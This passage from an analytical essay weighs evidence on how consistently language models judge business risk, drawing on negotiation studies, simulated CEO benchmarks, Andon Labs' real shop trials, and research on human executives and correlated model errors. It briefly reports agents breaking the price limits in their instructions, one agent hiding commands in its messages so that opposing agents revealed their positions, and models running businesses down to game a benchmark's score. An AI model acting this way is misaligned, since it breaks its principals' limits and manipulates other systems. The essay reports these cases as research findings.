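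In Microsoft's marketplace, the customers' agents had a more basic fault. They chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Since waiting for a better offer is a small gamble, one could call this extreme risk aversion, but it would be consistent. Taking the first offer also costs nothing when the later ones are no better, so the percentages don't show how much money the customers lost. Bansal and colleagues are right, though, that sellers in such a market would have more reason to answer quickly than to improve their offers.

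Some agents also broke their instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told buyers not to exceed a budget and sellers not to sell below wholesale cost. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. GPT-4.1 went over budget in 2.2% and sold below cost in 0.7%. Obeying a stated limit is simpler than judging risk, because nothing about the limit is uncertain.

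Zhu and colleagues also report that buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, by almost 9 percentage points at the extremes. Part of this difference must be arithmetic, because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only make a deal at a discount. It is more worrying that some buyers paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the buyer had revealed a generous budget and the seller had raised the price to match.

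### Where models negotiate well

Newer and larger models avoid some of these faults. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models bargained over supply contracts that set a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. In the main experiment, both sides used the same model.

| Models | Share of the available profit achieved | Contracts that lost money for one side |
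|---|---|---|
| Older or weaker, such as GPT-4o-mini | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Middle tier, such as GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Flagship, such as GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The three flagship models, all of which now have successors, came close to the theoretical maximum and avoided contracts that an owner would obviously regret. They were slow, averaging 3.25 rounds when the theoretical best was 1.25.

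The division of profit between buyer and seller depended on which developer's models were negotiating. When both sides used the same model, buyers got an average of 70% of the profit with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. When flagship models from different developers were paired, swapping their roles moved the division by 7 to 18 points. A model's tendency would be easier to allow for if a company always faced the same opponent.

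Few studies compare models with people directly, and their results differ. Liang and Xu cite work by Kirshner and colleagues in which models agreed more readily than people, which made the negotiations more efficient but possibly less equal. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people settled at about $230,000, the middle of the range that both sides could accept. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini drifted towards the seller's minimum of $225,000 whichever side they were on, which strongly favours the buyer. Both are small, old models, so larger, newer ones would probably compare better with people.

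The trial with real goods was tiny but went well. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had copies of its model Claude buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without anyone approving them, and the employees were broadly satisfied.

In parallel runs where no goods changed hands, Anthropic had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 negotiate for some people instead of Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them. The trial shows that a weaker negotiator can cost the person it represents money without that person noticing, but trading items such as an unwanted snowboard requires little judgement of risk.

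Walmart already has agents from a company called Pactum negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. As with small refunds, erratic judgement does limited harm in contracts this small, unless suppliers discover which wording gets them better terms.

### Price floors and fixed mandates

A firm can protect itself by setting its reservation value before the negotiation starts and not letting the model change it. The appliance company could set a floor of $7 million for the factory site and have ordinary software block any acceptance below that. The buyer's description of the site then couldn't lead the model to accept less.

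*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system for agreeing freight rates in which fixed rules calculate every price and a language model, if the firm uses one at all, only writes the messages. The model's attitude to risk therefore has no effect on the price. For weaker models, Liang and Xu recommend the less restrictive option of letting the model bargain freely but calculating the profit on each contract before accepting it.

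The limit should be in the software as well as, or even instead of, the prompt. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested sometimes broke clear limits in their prompts. Keeping the limit out of the prompt also prevents the model from revealing it. Several of the sellers in *LLM Rationalis?* revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions. The agent that won the most value in the MIT-led competition hid commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their positions.

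But a model that doesn't know its limit may bargain badly. Liang and Xu describe an experiment by Chen and Huang in which models acting as suppliers behaved stably only after someone told them their minimum profit. In the competition led by Vaccaro and colleagues, the best all-round agent prepared in private, including by setting a walk-away price. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still got more for itself than 93% of the other agents. One compromise is to give the model a target somewhat above the true minimum and keep the minimum itself in the software.

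Somebody still has to choose the floor price, and if a company asks a model to do it, the choice may be affected by the same unstable judgement of risk. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) asked models to set the lowest price a seller would accept for an item at auction. Telling the models to seek risk raised that price, while telling them to avoid risk barely changed it, which suggests that they were cautious by default. The company can still ask the question in several wordings and check the arithmetic before it involves the buyer.

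A floor only prevents sales below the minimum price. If the buyer would pay $9 million for the site and the model accepts $7.05 million, the software will approve the deal, even though a better negotiator might have won almost $2 million more. A floor also doesn't stop the model from refusing $7.4 million. To prevent that, the company needs a second rule, such as requiring the model to pass any offer above $7 million to a manager before turning it down. This rule matters most if the model's mood can change. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), buyers instructed to be angry rarely reached a deal, though they had the same economic limits as happy buyers.

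The floor must also apply to the value of the whole deal, including its conditions. A buyer might offer $7.2 million on condition that the company pays to clean up the soil, at an expected cost of $500,000. The offer clears a $7 million price floor but is worth only $6.7 million. The floor also has to change when new information changes the value of waiting. If the council publishes a report that raises the chance of permission to 70%, the expected value of waiting rises to $8.2 million, and a model still using the $7 million floor could sell for far too little. A company can handle this by letting a manager change the floor after checking the news, but never letting the model change it because of something the buyer wrote.

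### Mergers and labour disputes

The experiments cover haggling over consumer goods, simple supply contracts, auctions and small purchases. In these negotiations, the two sides bargain over a price and perhaps a few other terms, and both know fairly well what happens if they fail to agree. Liang and Xu, for instance, set the value of no deal at zero.

This leaves a large gap in the evidence for the sceptic's third premise, that unstable judgement carries over to real business decisions. None of these experiments gave a model an uncertain alternative like the council's decision, let the other side describe it in different ways, and measured the lowest price the model would take. Margolin's comes closest, but its effect appeared in one small model and not in another. The wording tests lead me to expect some effect in a negotiation without clear odds, but I don't know how large it would be.

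A merger is even further from what researchers have tested. The two companies negotiate for months over price, debts, jobs and who will run the combined firm, and the alternative to a deal may be another buyer who hasn't appeared yet. A board can set a minimum price, but it can't easily value every promise the other side might offer instead of money.

In a labour dispute, even the minimum is hard to set. Without a deal there may be a strike, and its length depends partly on what the two sides say to each other during the talks. An offer that looks generous on paper can prolong the strike if the workers find it insulting. The company therefore can't calculate its reservation value once and keep it fixed. A model in charge of the talks would have to keep judging the risk of a strike while reading what the union wrote about it.

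## How models do when they run a company

Suppose the kitchen appliance company tests two models on five identical simulated copies of itself. The first model earns $2 million in every copy. The second earns $15 million in one copy and goes bankrupt in the other four. If a bankrupt company counts as zero, the second model has the higher average, $3 million, but few owners would let it run their only company.

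The sceptic's third premise, that unstable judgement carries over to real business decisions, is mainly about reliability. The spread of results measures this better than the average, which measures competence.

In 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at Cambridge reported in Harvard Business Review that GPT-4o, running a car company in a business game, beat the best human players on most measures. But the game's virtual board dismissed it sooner, because it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a collapse in demand. GPT-4o is long out of date, and the newer simulations are much more detailed.

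### One software company, run three times

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put 16 models in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. Each model starts with $1 million and no customers. Over 500 simulated days, it sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and negotiates with large customers. Its score is the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

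The model isn't shown how satisfied its customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records, cancellations and a simulated social media feed. Development costs money at once but may bring in customers only weeks later, so feedback is slow, as it is for real executives.

Each model ran the company three times. The table gives the results for some of them.

| Model | Cash at the end of its best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
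|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |

The newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached far higher peaks than the older ones, but they went bankrupt just as often. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and ran out of money around day 190 in the other two. Its average is about $3.8 million if each bankruptcy counts as zero, so owners who cared only about expected value would give it their $1 million, but owners who could not afford to lose the company would not.

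Qwen 3.7 Max survived all three runs but never finished with more than 37% of its starting cash.

The cash figures are each model's best result out of three, which favours models whose results vary a lot. A model that earned $5 million every time would rank below GPT-5.6 Sol despite earning more on average.

Three runs are also too few to measure reliability. If all 16 models had the same 50% chance of going bankrupt in any run, about two would survive all three runs and about two would fail every time, just by luck. The actual numbers were three and four. The number of bankruptcies is therefore very weak evidence about which model is safer. The timing is stronger evidence for the weakest models, since Grok 4.20 never lasted longer than 59 days.

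An owner could also misjudge a model by evaluating it early. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 had spent its cash down to about $626,000 by day 30, and a nervous board might well have dismissed it then.

Because only the final cash counts towards the score, a model does well by letting the business run down near the end. In their best runs, both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left long before day 500. This is sensible in a game with a known last day, but the owners of a real company would presumably want it to keep operating.

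### The fixed rule that beat every model

As a baseline, Chen and colleagues also ran NovaMind with a fixed set of rules and no language model. The baseline set its prices once and never changed them. It spent $6,000 a day on development for a single group of customers and $750 a day on advertising to them, stopped that spending if cash fell to $100,000, and bought more computing capacity when usage rose. It ignored the social media feed, did no market research and negotiated with nobody. It finished with $15.8 million, more than any model.

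The rule had two advantages over the models. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same simulated market and reported the best one, while each model had three attempts. Nobody could have picked the best version with confidence on day one. The rule also used the simulator's own table of which advertising channel worked best for each group, while the models had to infer this from their records.

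Even so, a simple plan, followed consistently, could make a lot of money in NovaMind's market. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that an ideal manager could have made $2.2 billion. The models had the tools to follow a plan like the rule's, but they went bankrupt in more than half of the 48 runs.

### Whether the spread comes from unstable judgement of risk

GPT-5.6 Sol's three results differed, but that doesn't prove its judgement of risk is inconsistent. Every run began with the same instructions and the same company, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare two wordings of the same facts, so the differences alone don't show a framing effect.

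All the runs also used the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates chance events. Each run therefore started with the same world, and most of the difference between runs must have begun with the model's own choices. This run-to-run variation grows much larger over a long simulation. A model that happens to spend a little more on advertising in the second week has different customers by the tenth, and faces different decisions from then on.

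A steady attitude to risk can also produce widely varying results. A manager who would always choose the bread-machine relaunch over a safe sale is consistent, even though the relaunch earns nothing half the time. To find out whether a model's judgement changes, a researcher would have to stop the simulation on one day and give the model the same decision many times.

The models' notes to themselves give some idea of how they approached risk. Claude Opus 4.7 soon settled into spending less, waiting and protecting its cash. Opus 4.8 tried many things early and became passive once it had built up a reserve, while Claude Fable 5 kept revising its plan until late in the run. These notes come from each model's best run, so they help explain why one model did better than another, but not why the same model's results varied between runs.

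Wording could still affect the model's decisions, most likely through its notes. At the start of each simulated week, the software deletes the record of everything the model has done except the notes it keeps for itself. The model might spend differently if last week's notes emphasised the customers it lost than if they gave the same figures as customers kept. In Zheng's investment experiment, text that the model had just written influenced its next choice in much the same way. This would be straightforward to test by saving the company's position on one day, writing the notes both ways, and running each version fifty times.

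NovaMind therefore supports Premise 3 only indirectly. An owner has good reason to worry when the same model, starting from the same position, finishes one run with $11 million and two with nothing. But if bad planning or poor notes caused the bankruptcies, asking the model each question in two wordings will not prevent more of them.

### Eight models in one market

In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) had models run competing companies, and repeated the simulation often enough to give more evidence about their reliability. In each market, eight companies started with $500,000 each and the same inventory, and sold to the same customers for 500 simulated days. Their chief executives could change prices, orders, marketing and research once a week. In some of the 27 markets, a fixed rule replaced one of the models, so the eight models and the rule each had 24 results.

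| Chief executive | Average gain or loss | Bankruptcies in 24 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | −$47,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | 9 |

Five of the eight models did worse than a rule that lost money. This rule is a fairer comparison than NovaMind's, because Yan and colleagues chose it in a separate search over 75 simulated markets. They also compared models with something even simpler, a company whose chief executive never changed anything. In the one set of markets where they tested this, Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than that company by about $132,000, and Doubao Seed 1.8 by about $338,000.

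The top two models look competent and reliable. Neither went bankrupt in 24 results. A model with a 10% chance of bankruptcy per run would avoid it in 24 independent runs only about 8% of the time. However, the results are not fully independent, because they come from only three random seeds and many of the markets had nearly the same competitors.

Yan and colleagues ran the markets for one seed two more times, which shows how much the results vary under the same starting conditions. GPT-6 Astra came first in all three runs, with average gains of $91,000, $55,000 and $105,000. GPT-5.6 Sol gained $87,000, $17,000 and $67,000. Qwen 3.8 Max lost $20,000, gained $26,000 and then lost $52,000, so its small average profit in the main results could easily have been a small loss.

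GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both simulations. At NovaMind, it went bankrupt in two of three runs and lost to the fixed rule. In the newer simulation, it didn't go bankrupt in any of 24 runs and beat the fixed rule. Because the same model got both results, the newer simulation doesn't show that models have overtaken fixed rules since the summer.

The two simulations differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. NovaMind starts without customers and has to spend heavily before it earns anything, which may make bankruptcy more likely. The program that gives the model tools and stores its notes also differs. Chen and colleagues found that changing this program alone can have a large effect. When they ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in coding programs made by the models' developers, instead of a simple program built for the test, both models took fewer actions per day and earned less.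 The appliance company would have to test the whole system it plans to use, in a business like its own.

Models have clearly become more competent. OpenAI's best result at NovaMind rose from $33,000 with GPT-5.5 to $11.3 million with GPT-5.6 Sol. It is hard to tell how much GPT-6 Astra improves on Sol. Astra's average in the shared market was $19,000 higher, but Sol's own average moved by $70,000 between repeats of the same markets. Sol's advantage over the rule playing the same company was also slightly larger than Astra's, at $132,000 against $116,000. The stronger evidence for Astra is that it finished first in every repeat. Astra is the newest model in either simulation, and developers have released others since.

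### Deciding between advisers

Chief executives usually have to consider conflicting advice from colleagues as well as data. A second benchmark, also called CEO-Bench but unrelated to the one from Princeton, tests how models handle such advice. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe its 13 scenarios, in which a company must move money between its divisions. Four advisers, responsible for finance, technology, operations and marketing, each know something the others don't and recommend different things. The model has to choose a plan and state how much money to move.

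Of the models' 65 plans, 60 were valid, meaning they obeyed rules such as limits on how much each division could receive. The models were much worse at judging how bold to be. On a 100-point scale, four of the five models scored between 82 and 93 for validity and Nemotron-9B scored 79, but all five scored between 58 and 70 for boldness. In 21 of the 65 cases, the model moved less money than the company's situation called for.

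Claude 3.5 Haiku was much bolder in one scenario than in another. In the first, a company has enough cash for 8.2 months and a lot of debt. Its marketing chief wants to move 20–25% of the capital into a growing division, while its finance chief warns that a large shift could lead the bank to review the loan. The model moved 21%, following the marketing chief's advice almost completely. In the second, a division that the company has been funding for its growth has just lost 35% of its potential market. The model moved only 3% out of it, explaining that the division still had long-term potential.

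The model was bold at the company least able to bear the risk and timid when the facts had plainly changed. This is closer to unstable judgement of risk than anything in the two long simulations, but the companies' circumstances differ, so it isn't a framing effect. In the first case the model seems to have followed one adviser, a habit that anyone could exploit against the appliance company just by writing the most forceful memo. In the second it seems to have stuck to its earlier decisions.

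The evidence is thin, though. Dai and colleagues ran each model once per scenario, so chance could explain either answer. Most of the models were small, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is old. The advisers also couldn't argue back, because a single model produced both their views and the final decision.

The boldness score also depends on the researchers' idea of a good answer. In the scenario with the indebted company, the technology chief advises that the growing division can't absorb more than an extra 6% without new infrastructure. Gemma-4-27B moved 14% into it and got 82 out of 100, while Nemotron-9B moved 6% in total and got 61 for being too cautious. A careful finance director might have preferred Nemotron's plan.

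### Vending machines, a shop and a café

Andon Labs has tested models in real businesses, where, unlike in simulations, customers may complain to a newspaper and staff may be late. In 2025, it and Anthropic put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, in charge of a small vending business in Anthropic's office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the model's instructions, which were to make a profit and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

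The first phase of Project Vend went badly. For the second, Anthropic used newer Claude models, revised the instructions and added tools, and the shop did better. Because all three changed together, a company can't tell from these results how much a better model alone would help.

The models were persistently too eager to please customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. One agent offered customers credits for future purchases at its happy-hour price, which amounted to borrowing from them on terrible terms. It also focused more on the trust and business scores that a customer had asked it to put in every message than on its profit.

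Andon Labs' most ambitious trial is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease and gave a $100,000 budget and a company credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. SFist (2026) reported that Luna also failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day.

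Luna's analysis could be sensible. In the post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote 13 days after the shop opened that novelty would bring people in once, and that only good stock, prices and supplier relationships could sustain a three-year lease. After about five months, the shop had lost almost $40,000, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), which cites Time.

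That loss is poor evidence that the AI manager is incompetent. Many new shops lose money at first, the founders hadn't expected this one to make much money, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, doubts that the shop has any clear purpose except to promote Andon Labs. If that is right, the publicity may be worth more than the $40,000.

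The company's café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, is doing no better. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in. Paying for a model to think hard about every decision is ruinous for a quiet café but a small expense for a large company. At NovaMind, the model fees for Claude Fable 5's $12.6 million run were $265.

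Each of these businesses has run only once, so they offer a little evidence about the models' competence and none about how much results would vary between runs. Luna lost $40,000 running Andon Market on one street with one set of staff, and nobody can restart the business to see whether that would happen again.

### The dismissal at Andon Market

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. News reports called this the first time an AI boss had fired a person, but the details make it look much less like a decision the model made alone.

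Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Stan reports that Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training but took no formal action while the lateness continued. Eventually someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to look up its rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after the person told it that the worker had already been warned and prompted it further. People at Andon Labs, the worker's legal employer, then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

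Luna was at the level on the delegation scale where a model recommends actions for approval, and it needed prompting even to do that. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

The delay was a failure of reliability and had little to do with risk. Luna's rule was clear, and the worker had plainly broken it. Like the models at NovaMind, Luna depended on its stored notes, and it didn't check the right one. Ordinary software that counted late arrivals and sent an alert after the third would have prevented the delay, just as a price floor in software stops a negotiator from selling too low.

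The change from a warning to dismissal is harder to judge. Luna had been told that the worker had already had warnings, which might change a sensible manager's mind. But the person who told it this had also raised the subject, asked whether the worker was a good fit and kept prompting after the first answer. Luna may have been responding to the earlier warnings or just agreeing with that person. Andon Labs could test this by replaying the conversation with the same attendance record and a manager who wants to keep the worker.

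## Whether human executives judge risk more consistently

If the appliance company takes the bread-machine decision away from a model, the decision goes back to a chief executive, a finance director and a board. They also read slanted memos, have good and bad weeks, and want to meet their targets. The sceptic's fourth premise is that human executives are a better alternative, so it would be unfair to compare a model with a perfect reasoner instead of with people like these.

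### How managers think about risk

In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) reviewed studies of managers and found three ways in which managers' thinking differs from decision theory. Managers pay little attention to estimates of how likely each outcome is. Their choices depend heavily on which performance targets they are focusing on. They also insist that taking risks is different from gambling.

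A manager can be right to ignore a stated probability, because the "60% chance of success" in a board paper is often a guess by someone who wants the project approved. A manager who discounts that figure may do better than a reasoning model that uses it to calculate an expected value. But a manager who would make the same choice at 30% as at 60% isn't weighing the risk.

Executives' attention to targets is closer to the inconsistency found in models. Suppose the appliance company is heading for a profit of $10 million, after $9 million last year, and the board's target is $11 million. A chief executive who compares the forecast with last year's profit is $1 million ahead and may want to protect the lead, but the same executive comparing it with the target is $1 million behind and may gamble to catch up. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*,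 found that most managers took risks when returns were below target, though many turned cautious once a loss could ruin the firm.

A missed target may also cost the chief executive a bonus, which gives the executive, but not the owners, a reason to gamble. A model has no bonus to lose, but a prompt that stresses the target might push it to gamble too.

These studies are around forty years old, and managers have since heard a great deal about biases, but this may not have helped much. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony wrote that, in their experience, executives' awareness of biases had done little to improve business decisions, though they didn't measure this.

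Managers can also judge risk consistently in a way that costs their company's owners money. In *A bias against investment?* (2011), Koller, Lovallo and Williams used a survey of executives to argue that bias was one reason companies were investing too little. Their follow-up, *Overcoming a bias against risk* (McKinsey, 2012), reported that managers were as cautious about small investments as about large ones.

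Caution makes sense for an investment that could bankrupt the firm, but much less for a small one. Suppose the appliance company can spend $1 million on a new toaster, with an even chance of getting back $3 million or nothing. The expected profit is $500,000, but half the time the company loses its million. If it backs 20 such products that succeed or fail independently, the expected profit is $10 million, and the chance of losing money overall is only about 6%. A manager who rejects each one because it might fail is consistent, but gives up that $10 million in expected profit. The manager may be cautious because a failed toaster could easily hurt the career of whoever proposed it, even though it would barely affect the company.

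Several of the newest models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested behaved more sensibly in this respect, becoming more cautious as the stakes rose. But the managers and the models answered different questions, so their results can't show which group responds better overall to the size of the stakes.

### Noise audits

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variation in professional judgements. It occurs between people and within one person, who may decide the same case differently on a Monday and a Wednesday. To measure noise, a company runs a noise audit, in which many employees judge the same case separately.

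The best-known audit took place at a large insurance company in 2015. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, Kahneman gave a series of cases to 48 underwriters, who decide what premium to charge for a risk. The blogger Jason Collins explains that disagreement between two people is usually measured by dividing the difference between their figures by the average of the two. By this measure, premiums of $9,500 and $10,500 differ by 10%, and premiums of $7,250 and $12,750 differ by 55%.

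strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that when Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, who wrote *Noise*, asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%. The actual median difference was 55% for the underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters at the same company, who decide how much to pay out. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes a similar test at an investment firm, where analysts valued a company from identical accounts and any two valuations differed by 44% on average.

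Setting a premium is reasonably close to the judgement an executive needs, because an underwriter who charges too little takes on a bad risk and one who charges too much loses the customer. But the audits compare different people. The 55% difference could arise even if each underwriter is consistent, with one always cautious and another always bold. The figure is therefore more relevant to a department, where a customer gets whichever underwriter is free, than to a firm with one chief executive.

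For a single decision-maker, the relevant noise is the variation in that person's own judgements, which Sibony calls occasion noise. The audit figures don't measure it separately. The students who valued gambles for Tversky and Kahneman in several sessions showed a lot of it, but executives may be more consistent than students.

The underwriters' 55% is not comparable to a model's wording gap of, say, 62 points, because the 55% is a difference between prices and the wording gap is a difference between shares of choices. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give a model the underwriters' cases many times and calculate the percentage difference between its prices in the same way.

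Kahneman and Sibony recommend replacing some human judgements with algorithms, because an algorithm returns the same answer to the same case every time. A fixed formula does this, but a language model does not always. An insurer that replaced its 48 underwriters with one model would remove the differences between underwriters, but the model might still judge the same case differently on different occasions. The audits are therefore a stronger argument for simple rules than for language models.

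### Framing effects in professionals

Professional training doesn't seem to protect people from framing effects. In 1986, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave the better chance of being alive after five years, but 10 patients in 100 died during or soon after the operation. Radiation was preferred by 18% of people when the outcomes were given as numbers of survivors, and by 44% when the same outcomes were given as numbers of deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than among patients.

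That is a shift of 26 points, almost as large as the smallest gap Chandramouli and Gernand found in a model given no extra information. The tasks are too different for a closer comparison. Chandramouli and Gernand also cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger, which found that framing reliably affects people but that the size of the effect depends on how researchers design the task.

The human participants in the recent model studies, students in one and people recruited online in the other, are poor stand-ins for executives. Ge and colleagues checked attention by looking for online participants who spent less than eight seconds on each question. An executive considering an acquisition has months to decide, with help from a finance department and outside lawyers. Neither group of participants was risking a firm's money or had to answer to a board.

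More time and better staff would probably make executives less sensitive to wording, but the staff who prepare a board paper also choose its wording, and they often have a view about what the board should do. Given March and Shapira's finding about gambling, a chief executive who believes that hard work can make an acquisition succeed may not see it as the same sort of choice as a lottery with fixed odds. Even a test of real executives on the disease problem might therefore reveal little about how they judge acquisitions. A sceptic who uses this argument to defend executives has to accept it for models too, which makes the third premise, that test results carry over to business, harder to defend.

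Human judgement of risk is visibly inconsistent, and nobody has shown that executives are more consistent than a good reasoning model. Premise 4 therefore has little support so far as a claim about consistency, and the sceptic has better arguments elsewhere. The most useful experiment would give working executives and current models the same realistic board papers, each in two versions, one describing the outcomes as gains and the other as losses. Each executive would see only one version.

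### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose 100 companies must each decide whether to settle a claim, and a wrong decision costs $1 million. In the first case, a different manager decides for each company, each manager has a 10% chance of error, and their errors are unrelated. In the second, every company uses the same model, which also has a 10% chance of error, but its errors have a shared cause, such as a standard form that describes every claim as a loss, so the copies are either all right or all wrong.

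| Who decides | Expected total loss | Chance of losing $20 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| 100 managers with unrelated errors | $10 million | about 0.2% |
| 100 copies of one model with a shared error | $10 million | 10% |

The error rates are identical, but when the model fails, the companies lose $100 million together. An investor who owned shares in all of them would much prefer the managers. People also have more reason to exploit shared errors, because a buyer who finds wording that makes one company's model overly cautious can use it against every other company with the same model.

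Both rows are exaggerated. Copies of a model read different documents and vary from run to run, so they won't all fail at once. Managers read the same business press and hire the same consultants, and inside a company they influence one another. Sibony points out that when the boss gives an opinion first, everybody else drifts towards it. A committee of ten that works this way may provide little more than one judgement.

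Different models make many of the same mistakes, so a company may not avoid shared errors by asking models from several developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

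Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it. To work out how many independent opinions such a panel is worth, Kohli used the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For the nine models, φ was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Having the models reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

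Kohli estimates that ten people doing the same tasks are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This suggests that people bring more independent opinions than models do, though the comparison favours people somewhat. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from what most of 100 people had said, so models that shared an unusual but defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence would all count as mistaken.

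The same problem weakens the idea of having a second model check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' separate rates of accepting false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5% and the errors are unrelated, both models accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. In tests of 15 open models, the correlation between their written answers averaged about 0.25. With that figure, the rate rises to 2.1%, about four times as high. Second opinions still help, but a company that assumed independence would badly overestimate how much.

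Choosing the two models from different families made little difference. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their written answers, errors were less correlated in mixed pairs. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

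None of these three studies involved decisions about risk. Ge and colleagues did test models on gambles, and their results were similar. The choices of the leading conversational models, which came from four different developers, had correlations above 0.8 with one another, and much of this similarity came from shared departures from expected value. The reasoning models also made similar choices, but mainly because they all tended to choose the option with the higher expected value, which is a better reason to agree. A company that wants an independent second opinion on a gamble would probably get more from pairing a conversational model with a reasoning model than from pairing two models of the same type from different developers.

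Kim and colleagues also simulated a whole job market, in which up to 20 firms each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked at random. The result shows how much the models agree but doesn't show how often they are wrong, because 20 flawless recruiters filling the same job would also reject the same people. For acquisitions or investment plans, where firms profit by doing something their rivals don't, agreement alone could be a disadvantage.

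### Questioning a person and testing a model

A board can ask its chief executive why the company went to court, compare the answer with last year's, and dismiss the chief executive if the answer is unsatisfactory. Owners can sometimes sue a director, but they can't sue a model. The board can question a model too, but its explanation may have little to do with what produced the choice, and a copy in a new conversation has no memory of making it. People also rationalise their decisions, but they can be held to their earlier explanations.

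The threat of dismissal discourages reckless bets, but it probably also encourages the excessive caution about small projects that the McKinsey survey found. Owners who want a manager to back 20 small projects have to convince the manager that a few failures won't be career-ending.

Models are much easier to test than human executives. Before letting a model decide anything, the appliance company could give it each of the two settlement memos 1,200 times, which would measure the wording gap to within about 4 percentage points. A board choosing a chief executive has interviews, references and perhaps three or four big past decisions, whose results also depended on luck and other people's work. It can't check the candidate's consistency by repeating a question, because the candidate would notice.

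Being able to test a model's judgement of risk helps only if the company does the testing. If a company gives a model authority just because the model performed well in a demonstration, the company has no record of its decisions to examine, and the model has no career to lose if it decides badly.

### Good forecasts and good decisions

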